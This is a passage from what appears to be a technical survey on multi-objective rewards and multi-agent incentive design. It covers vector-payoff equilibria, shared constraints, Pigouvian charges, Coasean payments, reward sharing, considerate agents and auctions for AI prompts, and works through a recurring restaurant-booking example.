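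Using two reward numbers instead of one solves the problem. Action 1 earns (0, 0), action 2 earns (1, −1), and a policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies have first returns of about 4.7 and 5.3, and their second returns are the negatives of these. Of the other two policies, one has a first return of 0, which is below the first minimum, and the other has a first return of 10 but a second return of −10, which is below the second minimum.

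The second number is the negative of the first, so the two minimums together require one return to stay between 2 and 8. The additional power in this example comes from having both an upper and a lower limit, not from a second kind of value. An agent that remembered its previous action could also earn a scalar reward for choosing a different one.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to the syntax of a sentence and the preference it represents to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward leaves the preference unchanged. Languages for stating goals differ in which preferences they can express and in how easily a program can work with them. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow. In Abel and Ho's comparison, absolute priorities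 and constraints both express more than Markov rewards, but only constraints keep this convenience. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt.

### Whether the goal or the axiom is at fault

When a goal breaks an axiom, the goal may be irrational or the axiom may be too strict. The timing axiom is clearly too strict as a rule for all goals, because wanting exactly one table is not irrational. It is better understood as a test of whether the state records enough about the past.

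When a goal violates continuity, the problem is usually with the goal rather than with the single reward number. A taxi that gave safety absolute priority would never leave the garage if parking were even slightly safer than driving. People who say safety comes first generally mean that it has a very high weight, which a single number can express.

Independence is harder to judge. The deployer described earlier tosses a coin to keep average harm within the limit. If the coin lands on aggression, the diners will certainly lose 2, which is over the limit. An agent that applied its goal again at that point would refuse to go ahead, so the plan works only if the agent carries out a choice it would no longer make, which counts against the goal. Average limits make more sense over many evenings, but then the deployer can often limit the actual total instead, and a utility function over histories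 can penalise any excess.

Hamidi and Deacon raise the same issue in their evolutionary critique. They argue that an animal's needs are limits it must stay within, since the wrong temperature or water level can kill it, and that gathering food within a "survival budget" violates independence. Such a budget does violate independence if it caps the probability of death. But an animal could instead value each outcome by the food it gets if it survives and at 0 if it dies. That goal takes the lethal limits into account and satisfies independence.

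Some violations of independence look reasonable. Suppose two equally deserving parties want the last table. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either party, although one of them gets it anyway. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) suggests one way to allow for this. It applies independence only to chance in the environment and exempts the agent's own randomising, so an agent can consistently value a random policy. Another option is to count the toss as part of the history, so that winning the table by a fair toss differs from getting it through favouritism. A scalar utility can then rank the toss first. But if defenders of the reward hypothesis can redescribe the outcomes whenever a goal breaks an axiom, the hypothesis rules out very little.

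Completeness matters most for harm to outsiders. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution violates completeness because nothing ranks grass against grasshoppers, which live in different niches. This shows that evolution isn't maximising a single score across species, but not that any particular animal or designer has an incomplete goal. A stronger counterexample is a deployer who sincerely can't say how much it would have to earn to justify a loss to diners. Completeness seems too demanding a description of that deployer's values.

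An agent with two separate reward numbers still has to choose an action. Against a restrained rival, aggression changes the payoffs to the deployer and the diners from (3, 0) to (5, −2). If the deployer accepts aggression after seeing both numbers, it in effect values each unit of the diners' loss at no more than one unit of its own earnings. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people review and adjust such trade-offs after deployment, which is useful when people disagree about how to weigh the two payoffs. Keeping the numbers separate makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to decide it, and the diners may have no say.

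## Games in which each agent has several objectives

When several agents each pursue more than one objective, scoring the objectives separately can leave the game with no equilibrium, or with so many that we can predict almost nothing about how the agents will act.

In a game with vector payoffs, each joint action gives every agent a list of numbers, one per objective. Each agent usually also has a utility function that turns its list into a single score. As with a single agent, one can either score each outcome and average the scores, or average the lists and score the result. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) recommends the first method if the user cares about a single play, and the second if the user cares about many plays together. The paper proves that the two methods agree when utilities are weighted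 sums, but with other utilities they can differ greatly.

### A game without an equilibrium

Suppose two booking agents each reserve one table, either early or late. Both receive the same list, the number of early tables followed by the number of late ones, so the possible lists are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Agent 1's deployer wants both tables in the same sitting, and its utility is the sum of the squares of the two numbers. Agent 2's deployer wants one table in each sitting, and its utility is the product of the two numbers. Each deployer applies its utility to the average list.

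Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 choose late. The average list is $(2 - p - q,\; p + q)$. Writing $d = p + q - 1$ for the imbalance, the scores are

$$U_1 = 2 + 2d^2, \qquad U_2 = 1 - d^2$$

Agent 2 can always restore balance by setting $q = 1 - p$, so $d$ must be 0 at any equilibrium. But agent 1 then scores 2, and it can raise this to at least 2.5 by always choosing whichever sitting agent 2 chooses more often. So no pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

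If the deployers score each outcome instead, the same game becomes an ordinary one:

| | Agent 2 early | Agent 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 early** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 late** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ, as in matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability. Agent 1 then scores 3 on average and agent 2 scores 0.5.

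Nash's existence proof relies on the fact that a random policy earns at least as much as the worst action it mixes. That fails when agents score their average results. If agent 2 tosses a fair coin, agent 1 scores 2.5 by always choosing early or always choosing late, but only 2 by tossing a coin too. Agent 1 would therefore gain 0.5 by switching to either action, but because the two gains are equal, Nash's adjustment rule leaves both agents' coin tosses unchanged.

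This game is a two-action example from Rădulescu and colleagues with the payoffs halved. They used a three-action version to prove that equilibria need not exist when agents score averages. They also studied whether a mediator who recommends actions could help. If the agents average over all the recommendations they might receive, there is no correlated equilibrium either. If each agent receives one recommendation that never changes, independent random recommendations satisfy their definition of a correlated equilibrium, but that definition considers only switches to another fixed action. Agent 2 scores 0.75 by following either recommendation, and could score 1 by ignoring it and tossing a coin to choose its action.

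### When an equilibrium exists

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) proves that an equilibrium exists if every agent's utility is continuous and quasiconcave. A utility is quasiconcave if a mixture of two payoff lists never scores below the lower-scoring one. Agent 2's product is quasiconcave, but Agent 1's sum of squares is not, since (2, 0) and (0, 2) each score 4 while their average, (1, 1), scores 2.

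Even where an equilibrium exists, scoring and averaging in the wrong order can give the wrong prediction. Röpke and colleagues describe a small gym shared by an occasional visitor, who scores each workout, and an athlete, who multiplies average cardio by average strength. The visitor always runs. The athlete does best by splitting the time equally between running and lifting, which gives an average of 2.5 for both cardio and strength, and a score of 6.25. A model that scored each of the athlete's workouts separately would give running and lifting 4 each, and would show no benefit from combining them.

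One can also treat each probability as an action. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to convert games with vector payoffs into games with single payoffs and infinitely many actions, and vice versa. The idea suggests a way to restore equilibrium in the booking game. Agent 1 tosses a coin once to choose a sitting and books that sitting forever, while agent 2 tosses a new coin every evening. They score 2.5 and 0.75, and neither can gain by switching. This works only if agent 2 never learns how agent 1's coin landed, because if it did, it would move to the other sitting.

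### Pareto–Nash equilibrium

Another approach uses no utility functions. One list of rewards dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Policies form a Pareto–Nash equilibrium if no agent, by changing only its own policy, can get an average list that dominates its current one.

*On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (Ismaili, 2018) points out an advantage of this definition. If agents don't randomise, the Pareto–Nash equilibria include every equilibrium that could result from combining each agent's objectives into a single utility, as long as that utility rises with each objective. A designer can therefore rule out some outcomes without knowing the deployers' priorities.

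Often, though, the definition of Pareto–Nash equilibrium rules out very little. Suppose each agent in the single-round booking game has two objectives, its own earnings and the diners' payoff. More aggression always raises its earnings and lowers the diners' payoff, so none of its policies dominates another. Every combination of policies is then a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, including those with the best and worst outcomes in the game. The same is true of the early-or-late game, which had no Nash equilibrium.

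Ismaili calculates how quickly the number of equilibria grows in a random game with $n$ agents and α actions each, where β of an agent's actions are undominated for each combination of the others' actions. A given joint action is an equilibrium with probability $(\beta/\alpha)^n$, and there are $\alpha^n$ joint actions, so the expected number of equilibria is $\beta^n$. With a single objective, β is almost always 1, so the expected number is also 1. With five agents and β = 2, the expected number is 32, and the actual number is between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8.

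Someone has to weigh the objectives to choose among these equilibria. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Wang (2025) extends the Pareto–Nash equilibrium to Markov games. Wang proves that a set of strategies is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent maximises a weighted sum of its objectives, for some choice of positive weights. Every Pareto–Nash equilibrium is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium under some set of scalar rewards, although Wang calls the single-reward approach a bottleneck.

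In the booking game, let both agents put weight $w$ on their own earnings and $1 - w$ on the diners' payoff:

| Weight on own earnings | Equilibria | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both restrained | 6 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Either agent aggressive alone, or both randomise | 3 if one is aggressive alone |
| Above 2/3 | Both aggressive | −2 |

Deployers can gain by misstating these weights, as they can with other rewards. Suppose both deployers have a true weight of $w = 0.6$. Deployer 1 scores 2.2 if its agent is the lone aggressor and −0.8 if the rival is. If it gives its agent a weight of 0.9, the agent is always aggressive, and the rival's best response is restraint. *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games* (2026) automates this kind of choice. Its agent varies the weights it learns with but evaluates the results with its true weights. In a game with two equilibria, the agent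 reached the one it favoured about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for standard no-regret learning.

A team of agents can weight its objectives to serve a common purpose. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an equilibrium under fixed weights may serve the team's overall objective poorly, and searches for weights whose equilibrium serves it well.

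### Learning before the weights are known

Wang's algorithm explores without using any weights on the objectives, so that deployers can set or change theirs later. It explores where its model of the environment is least certain, and can then compute an approximate equilibrium for any weights without collecting more data. The guarantee covers all weights at once, but it assumes central control of exploration and a subroutine that finds exact Nash equilibria, which is a hard problem. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of joint actions.

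Wang tested a simplified version in four environments, each with two agents and two objectives:

- **Predator-prey:** The predators share the reward for each catch, but each pays for its own movement.
- **Traffic control:** Two neighbouring traffic signals balance the number of vehicles served against fairness between queues.
- **Resource race:** The agents compete for red and blue resources.
- **Negotiation:** The agents balance material gain against cooperation.

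In the table, the Nash gap is the most that either agent could gain by changing its policy while the other agent keeps its own. Wang estimated it by searching for better policies, so the true gap may be larger. The ranges cover four other training methods.

| Environment | Nash gap, Wang's method | Nash gap, others | Average utility, Wang's method | Average utility, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
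| Predator-prey | 10.5 | 25.5–26.3 | 19.2 | 2.1–4.4 |
| Traffic control | 7.1 | 13.7–14.2 | 15.0 | 7.7–8.1 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 15.5–18.9 | 19.0 | 9.0–13.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5–20.6 | 77.9 | 59.8–61.9 |

Wang argues that policies with a high average utility can still be unstable, because they may break down once one agent looks for a better policy. The table doesn't show this, since the same method is best on both measures in every case. Two other results support the argument better. In predator-prey, under the least stable of 60 test weightings, an agent could gain 43.4 by switching policies, more than twice the method's average utility. Wang also ran easier versions of the tasks, in which the best rewards were simple to find. In the easier traffic task, Wang's method and independent learning had almost the same average utility (34.6 and 34.1), but the Nash gap was 0.12 for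 Wang's method and 1.80 for independent learning.

The easier versions also show where the method's advantage comes from. It mostly disappeared there, so the original gains came from better exploration.

Even when the Nash gap is large, an agent that switches strategy can help the other agent too. When one predator switched to its best alternative, the other's average utility rose from 19.2 to 26.0, because the two share what they catch.

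### Equilibrium under a shared limit

A designer can set a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight in the reward. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) notes that when nations choose their own pollution levels, a treaty limit on all of them can guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Under such a limit, what each nation may emit depends on what the others emit. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) defines a constrained Nash equilibrium as a combination of policies that respects the limit and in which no agent can gain by switching alone to another policy that also respects it.

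Suppose a booking platform caps the diners' average loss at 2 per round. If the agents are aggressive with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the cap requires $p + q \leq 1$. More aggression always pays, so the agents use the whole allowance, and every way of dividing it is an equilibrium:

| Aggression ($p$, $q$) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
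| 0.5, 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The diners' average loss is the same in every equilibrium, so their protection no longer depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. But the cap has to bind both agents. If only agent 1 followed it, agent 2 would always be aggressive, and agent 1 would have to be restrained and earn nothing.

Jordan and Kamgarpour trace the conditions for the existence of an equilibrium to two older results. Gérard Debreu's 1952 result requires every agent to have a permitted action whatever the others do. A cap of 1 would violate this, because one fully aggressive agent would exceed it alone and leave the other with no permitted action. J. B. Rosen's 1965 result requires any mixture of two permitted combinations to be permitted too. A 10% limit on the chance that both agents are aggressive at once would violate this, because it permits (1,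 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where that chance is 25%.

Jordan and Kamgarpour need neither condition. Roughly, they require each agent's payoff and the limits to be well behaved as that agent alone changes its policy, and each agent to be able to move away from any limit it has reached. They also give a learning method for potential games, in which one function tracks every agent's gain from switching policies. The capped booking game is a potential game. Each agent follows its own payoff gradient, with a penalty that grows as it approaches the limit. The agents must start from a permitted combination of policies, which can be hard to find, although mutual restraint is an obvious one in the booking game.

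When agents share limits, there are usually many equilibria, and they can differ greatly. *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) computes two for a standard example of three polluters on a river. The polluters' activity levels are about 21, 16 and 3 in one equilibrium, and 0, 6 and 22 in the other.

Rosen proposed selecting equilibria by their shadow prices. An agent's shadow price is how much it would gain from a slightly looser limit. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that these prices stand in a fixed ratio in a normalized equilibrium. In the booking game the prices are $2 - q$ and $2 - p$, so requiring them to be equal selects the even split. This split gives the agents combined earnings of 4.5, the lowest of any equilibrium under the cap, even though it seems fair.

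A normalized equilibrium, in which all agents have the same Lagrange multiplier on a shared constraint, can produce strange behaviour. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) describes a race in which car 3 wants car 1 to beat car 2, and car 2 may not pass car 3. Car 3 should hold car 2 back, but in the normalized equilibrium it puts effort into moving forward, which gives car 2 more room.

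Other price ratios select other equilibria. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) shows that with a single shared limit, every equilibrium in which all the agents would gain from loosening that limit corresponds to some ratio. A designer can therefore look for a fair equilibrium by adjusting the ratio. With the cap, the designer doesn't have to weigh the diners' losses against the agents' earnings, but must still decide how much each agent's earnings should count relative to the other's.

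## Changing rewards so that harm to others counts

A designer can change each agent's reward to account for harm to others, instead of capping that harm, so that each agent still maximises a single number. Methods differ in who changes the reward and what they need to know.

### Charging for the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the harm it does to others. In the single-round booking game, an agent's aggression costs everyone else 5 if its rival is restrained and 6 if its rival is aggressive, so a charge equal to the full harm would depend on the rival's choice. A flat charge works too, because it only has to outweigh the agent's own gain from aggression, which is at most 2:

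| Charge on aggression | Equilibria | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both aggressive | −2 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Either agent aggressive alone, or both randomise | 3 if one is aggressive alone |
| Above 2 | Both restrained | 6 |

The charge moves money from an agent to the platform, so it doesn't affect welfare directly. To set it, the designer needs to know the most an agent can gain from aggression, but only roughly how much the diners lose. The platform also has to detect phantom bookings, and if it notices only half of them, the charge has to exceed 4.

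Setting the charge too high does no damage here, because restrained agents never incur it, but it can when the activity is sometimes useful. In the pricing example, a regulator that charged a seller for its rival's loss from a price cut but ignored the buyers' gain would prevent the cut and lower welfare by about 7.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, adjust the charge while the agents learn. Agent $i$ chooses a number $x_i$, such as how much to produce, and pays $p_i x_i$. If $\ell_i$ is its own cost and $\Phi$ is the cost to society, its externality is

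$$e_i(x) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}$$

After each round, the operator moves the charge a small step β towards this amount:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,p_i + \beta\, e_i(x)$$

If the charges and the agents both stop changing, each agent's charge equals its externality, and the outcome is the best one for society. The operator has to know how a small change in each agent's behaviour would affect that agent's cost and society's. For road tolls, this means observing the traffic on each road and knowing how quickly delays grow with traffic. The operator doesn't have to know how the agents learn, as long as they reach an equilibrium when the charges stay fixed. The social cost can include outsiders' losses if the operator can measure them.

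One assumption of the proof is that each set of charges has only one equilibrium. The booking game breaks this assumption because it has three equilibria when the charge is between 1 and 2. The method still works in this game because the harm is always at least 5, so the updates keep raising the charges. With β = 0.1 and charges that start at 0, both charges pass 2 within five updates if the agents settle into an equilibrium each time.

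Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, use reinforcement learning to train a central tax planner that sets the charges. The planner observes the whole state and every agent's action, then chooses what share of each agent's reward to take and how to divide the pool among the agents. Its own reward is the sum of the agents' rewards. In two standard test environments, it raised welfare above what earlier methods achieved.

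Their formula for the ideal tax can set it too low to deter harm, because it measures the total reward lost when one agent departs from the best joint action, which is the harm to others minus the agent's own gain. In the booking game without diners, the total falls from 6 to 5 when only one agent is aggressive. The tax would therefore be 1, too little to offset the aggressor's gain of 2, whereas Pigou's charge would be the rival's full loss of 3. The trained planner doesn't have to follow the formula, because its reward is the agents' total reward, but that total leaves out anyone who isn't an agent.

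### Giving every agent the same reward

A designer who controls all the agents can make welfare itself each agent's reward instead of using charges. Mutual restraint is then the booking game's only equilibrium. But each agent's reward now depends on what every agent did, so each has to work out how much its own action contributed. This is called the credit-assignment problem.

The problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose a platform runs 50 copies of the booking game and rewards all 100 agents with the total welfare. Each agent tries both actions equally often. One agent's aggression lowers the total by 4 on average, but the other 49 pairs make the total vary from round to round with a standard deviation of about 20. The agent needs about 400 rounds before the effect of its action is twice the standard error. If the reward covered only its own pair, it would need about four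 rounds.

One solution is to subtract a baseline, which is what welfare would have been if the agent had been restrained and everyone else had acted as they did. The agent's best response stays the same because the baseline doesn't depend on its action, and the subtraction cancels out the other 49 pairs. Aggression then scores −3 against a restrained rival and −5 against an aggressive one, while restraint scores 0. Garrido-Merchán combines this kind of baseline with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others.

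The Shapley value is another way to assign credit. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. When both booking agents are aggressive, welfare is 8 lower than under mutual restraint. The baseline attributes a loss of 5 to each agent, which adds up to 10, while the Shapley value attributes 4 to each, which adds up to the actual loss of 8. Both methods require the designer to calculate welfare for actions that nobody took, including what the diners would have lost.

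### Payments between agents

Competing deployers are unlikely to accept a shared reward, but they might pay each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if it is clear who has the right to do what, and bargaining is cheap, the parties will agree on payments that lead to the highest total payoff.

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an upstream firm whose pollution harms a firm downstream. Suppose the upstream firm sells its product at 10 per unit, making $q$ units costs it $q^2/2$, and each unit costs the downstream firm 4. The upstream firm earns most by making 10 units, but the two firms' joint profit is highest at 6. Cutting back from 10 to 6 costs the upstream firm 8 and saves the downstream firm 16, so both gain if the downstream firm pays the upstream firm between 8 and 16 to cut back. If the downstream firm had a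 right to clean water, the upstream firm would instead pay for permission to make the same 6 units. Joint profit would be the same, but the downstream firm would be much richer.

The textbook version assumes that both firms know all the profits. Scheid and colleagues replace the firms with two learners that don't. In each round, the upstream learner picks one of several actions and receives a random reward, while the downstream learner's reward depends on both learners' actions. If the upstream learner finds the action that is best for itself, and that action is bad for the pair, their lost welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the downstream learner plays.

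Payments can prevent this. Let $v(a)$ be the upstream learner's average reward from action $a$. The smallest payment that makes it willing to choose $a$ is

$$\tau^*_a = \max_{a'} v(a') - v(a)$$

The downstream learner finds this amount by binary search. It offers a fixed payment for the action over a long batch of rounds, checks whether the upstream learner usually accepts, and raises or lowers the offer. Once it has a price for every action, it runs a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown average rewards. The algorithm uses the downstream learner's rewards minus these prices.

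If both learners use UCB, a bandit algorithm from the pricing experiments, the welfare lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The loss per round therefore goes to zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a simulation with ten actions and five million rounds, payments moved the upstream learner from the action with the highest reward for itself to the one that was best for the pair. For a run of that length, the settings that the guarantee on lost welfare assumes would require about 6.3 million rounds for the search alone, so the guarantee is informative only for longer runs.

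*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the idea to Markov decision processes. The affected party (the principal) offers the agent a payment for each action in each state. The payment must cover the agent's immediate loss and everything it gives up later by taking that action. The principal again finds the payments needed by binary search, now over batches of episodes, and then uses reinforcement learning on its own rewards minus the payments.

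Helou proves that the welfare lost per episode goes to zero if the agent learns well enough and every state keeps recurring. The second condition effectively excludes irreversible harm. If a restaurant closes for good, the principal can't go back and try a different price. Helou also simulated an agent that could hurry to its goal and pollute, or take a detour that reduced pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised average welfare and lowered pollution, but the simulation didn't test the full method.

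In both papers, welfare is the sum of the two bargaining parties' payoffs. In the variant of the booking game where joint aggression gives each agent a payoff of 4, neither agent would pay the other for mutual restraint, because restraint would lower their combined payoff by 2. The diners would gain 4 from restraint, so they could offer the agents 3 for an enforceable promise of it, and everyone would be better off. But hundreds of diners would first have to find each other, agree on how to divide the payment, and deal with those who would rather let the others pay.

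### Sharing rewards

Agents can also take on part of each other's rewards. In *D3C* (2020), agents learn how much to mix their rewards by lowering an estimated upper bound on the price of anarchy. This improved results for each agent and for the group in several social dilemmas. In the booking game, suppose a share $m$ of each agent's reward comes from its rival's earnings and the rest from its own. Aggression then changes the agent's reward by $2(1-m) - 3m = 2 - 5m$ if the rival is restrained and by $1 - 5m$ if the rival is aggressive, so restraint is better whatever the rival does once $m$ is above 0.4.

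*Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to goals other than the agents' total reward, such as lower emissions. Pursuing such goals can help outsiders. In the variant where joint aggression gives each agent a reward of 4, restraint becomes dominant if more than 80% of each agent's reward comes from its rival's. The agents' total reward is then lower, but the diners are safe. A designer has to choose that share for the diners' sake, because agents that only wanted to raise their own total would not choose it.

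Redistributing rewards can't achieve every goal. Kwon and colleagues analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two agents chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1. If the agents can redistribute rewards but not destroy them, no mixture of their rewards leads one agent to settle above 1/2 and the other below it. Letting them destroy some of the reward removes this limit. If all the agents already have the same reward, redistribution changes nothing.

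In their traffic experiment, a new road gives all four drivers an incentive to take the same route, which raises the average commute from 65 minutes to 80. Agents given the goal of reducing carbon emissions learned to do so, but with somewhat longer commutes. Commutes were shortest when the goal also penalised inequality between drivers.

Kwon and colleagues also used Cleanup, a simulation in which seven agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. When all the agents received the total reward, two or three cleaned constantly while the others ate. Reward-sharing agents whose goal combined total reward with equality did about as well overall and shared the apples much more evenly. They also had the best average score with unfamiliar partners, perhaps because they had learned to take turns. These results come from only three training runs.

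### Learning incentives through a computed equilibrium

To choose payments in advance, a designer has to predict how agents will respond. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train one neural network to propose payments or taxes for a given game. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the resulting game. They then differentiate the designer's loss at that equilibrium to find how the first network should adjust its proposals.

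This requires the equilibrium to change smoothly as the payments change. Nash equilibria can appear or vanish when payments change slightly, as they do in the booking game when the charge passes 1 or 2. Thoma and colleagues therefore use approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. They always select the most random one, which is unique, though real agents may reach a different equilibrium.

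They tested games with up to 16 actions per player. In the contract task, a principal pays agents according to results because it can't see what they did. In the scheduling task, taxes spread jobs across machines so that the busiest machine finishes sooner. The table compares the average improvement according to the predicting network with the improvement according to an exact solver:

| Task | Equilibrium | Predicted improvement | Exact improvement |
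|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling | Correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Scheduling | Coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Most of the predicted gain disappeared in three of the four cases. With correlated equilibrium, the exact solver also showed that 48% of the contracts left the principal worse off than no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learned to exploit errors in the second. They suggest continuing to train the second network on the games the first one generates.

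The contract task also shows that a method for designing incentives can serve any objective. In this task, the objective is the principal's profit, and the agents' payoffs matter only because they determine how the agents respond.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

Charges and payments attach a price to particular actions. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for the situation it leaves behind. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward of

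$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V(s')$ is a possible value for the return that others could get from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much their welfare counts. One version uses the lowest possible $V(s')$ instead of the average. Another rewards the agent for leaving the environment in a state where others can still use their skills, even if nobody knows what they will want to do.

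The main experiments take place in a grid world where agents need a key to enter a factory and make a box. There is only one key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time, and the considerate agent's reward included a share of the other's rewards as they arrived:

| Caring coefficient | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total | What the considerate agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
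| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent go first |

Returning the key lowers the considerate agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient is above 1/90. Letting the other agent go first lowers the considerate agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the coefficient is above 1. In this example, a very small coefficient is enough to prevent nearly all the harm.

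Too large a weight can be wasteful. In another example, the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 each time someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the considerate agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also loses 50 by building a fence to keep out one other agent, which then has to take the longer path too.

Many earlier methods penalise side effects by comparing the world with a baseline, such as its initial state, or by measuring how much the agent has reduced its own future options. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote an objection from Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." For example, a penalty on all change would discourage a booking agent from releasing a spare table it held at the start of the evening, whereas a considerate agent would release the table because a diner could use it.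 Penalties based on the agent's own options can miss harm to others, since an agent that takes the only key may lock others out without losing any options itself.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by penalising an agent for leaving others worse off than at the start, without rewarding it for making them better off. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. The ordinary considerate agent moves the doll closer to most of them, while the combined version leaves it in place because moving it would put it further from one agent.

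The method can count people who have no agent, and even rivers or the climate, but somebody has to estimate what each of them stands to gain or lose. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't propose a way to obtain realistic estimates or to put different agents' rewards on the same scale. They also assume that other agents follow fixed policies. Because the additional reward arrives only when the task ends, an agent that expects it to be negative may avoid finishing the task.

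### Auctions for user prompts

A market can also decide which AI agent answers a user's prompt. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which agents bid for each prompt and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. Agents bid below their values to make a profit, so the prompt can go to an agent other than the one that values it most. For example, if one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 8 and bids 7, the second agent wins and the auction achieves 80% of the possible value.

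At any equilibrium in which agents never bid above their values, the auction achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare on average. Competition improves this bound. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value, the guarantee becomes

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

With α = 0.5 this is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if strong competitors are only usually present, but it improves with more of them. If agents reach 90% of the average highest value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee is about 63% with two such agents, 74% with four and 84% with 16.

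It also helps if the agents' values are independent, because an earlier result then guarantees about 86.5%. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee holds when the values are almost independent once the prompt is known. That condition is plausible if agents mostly do well or badly together because some prompts are harder than others. A platform can also improve conditions by screening out weak agents, or by entering its own model and bidding that model's true value.

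In a simulation with 110 language models and over 30,000 prompts, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and 98.8% when the researchers looked for a bad equilibrium. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best on average achieved 89.4%. The auction's remaining losses depended on competition. A group with one strong general model and three weak specialists lost 5.1% of the possible welfare, compared with 0.8% for a similar group with two general models and two specialists.

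These figures count only the bidders' profits and the platform's revenue. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues assume that users pay what an answer is worth to them, so users neither gain nor lose, and they leave out externalities such as an agent's private benefit from placing an advertisement. Suppose one agent values a prompt at 10 but its answer does 4 worth of harm to other people, while another values it at 8 and does no harm. A perfectly efficient auction picks the first agent, although the total would be 8 with the second and only 6 with the first. Charging the first agent 4 for the harm would correct this, but the platform would have to know about the harm before the auction.

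### Hidden harm, false reports and missing parties

Even a charge that deters the harm it measures can leave outsiders worse off, because agents may switch to a different kind of harm. Suppose booking agents can also hold a table and cancel at the last minute. This gives an agent 0.5 less reward than ordinary aggression and affects its rival in the same way, but it harms the diners by 3 instead of 2. Without a charge, both agents choose ordinary aggression and the diners lose 4. If the platform charges 3 for ordinary aggression but overlooks late cancellations, both agents switch and the diners lose 6.

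Agents can also misrepresent what an action is worth to them. In the pollution example, the upstream firm needs only 8 to cut back, but the downstream firm would pay up to 16. If the upstream firm refused every offer below 15 while the downstream firm was searching for the right price, it could capture most of the gain. The guarantee proved by Scheid and colleagues does not cover this behavior, because it assumes that the upstream learner accepts offers that benefit it.

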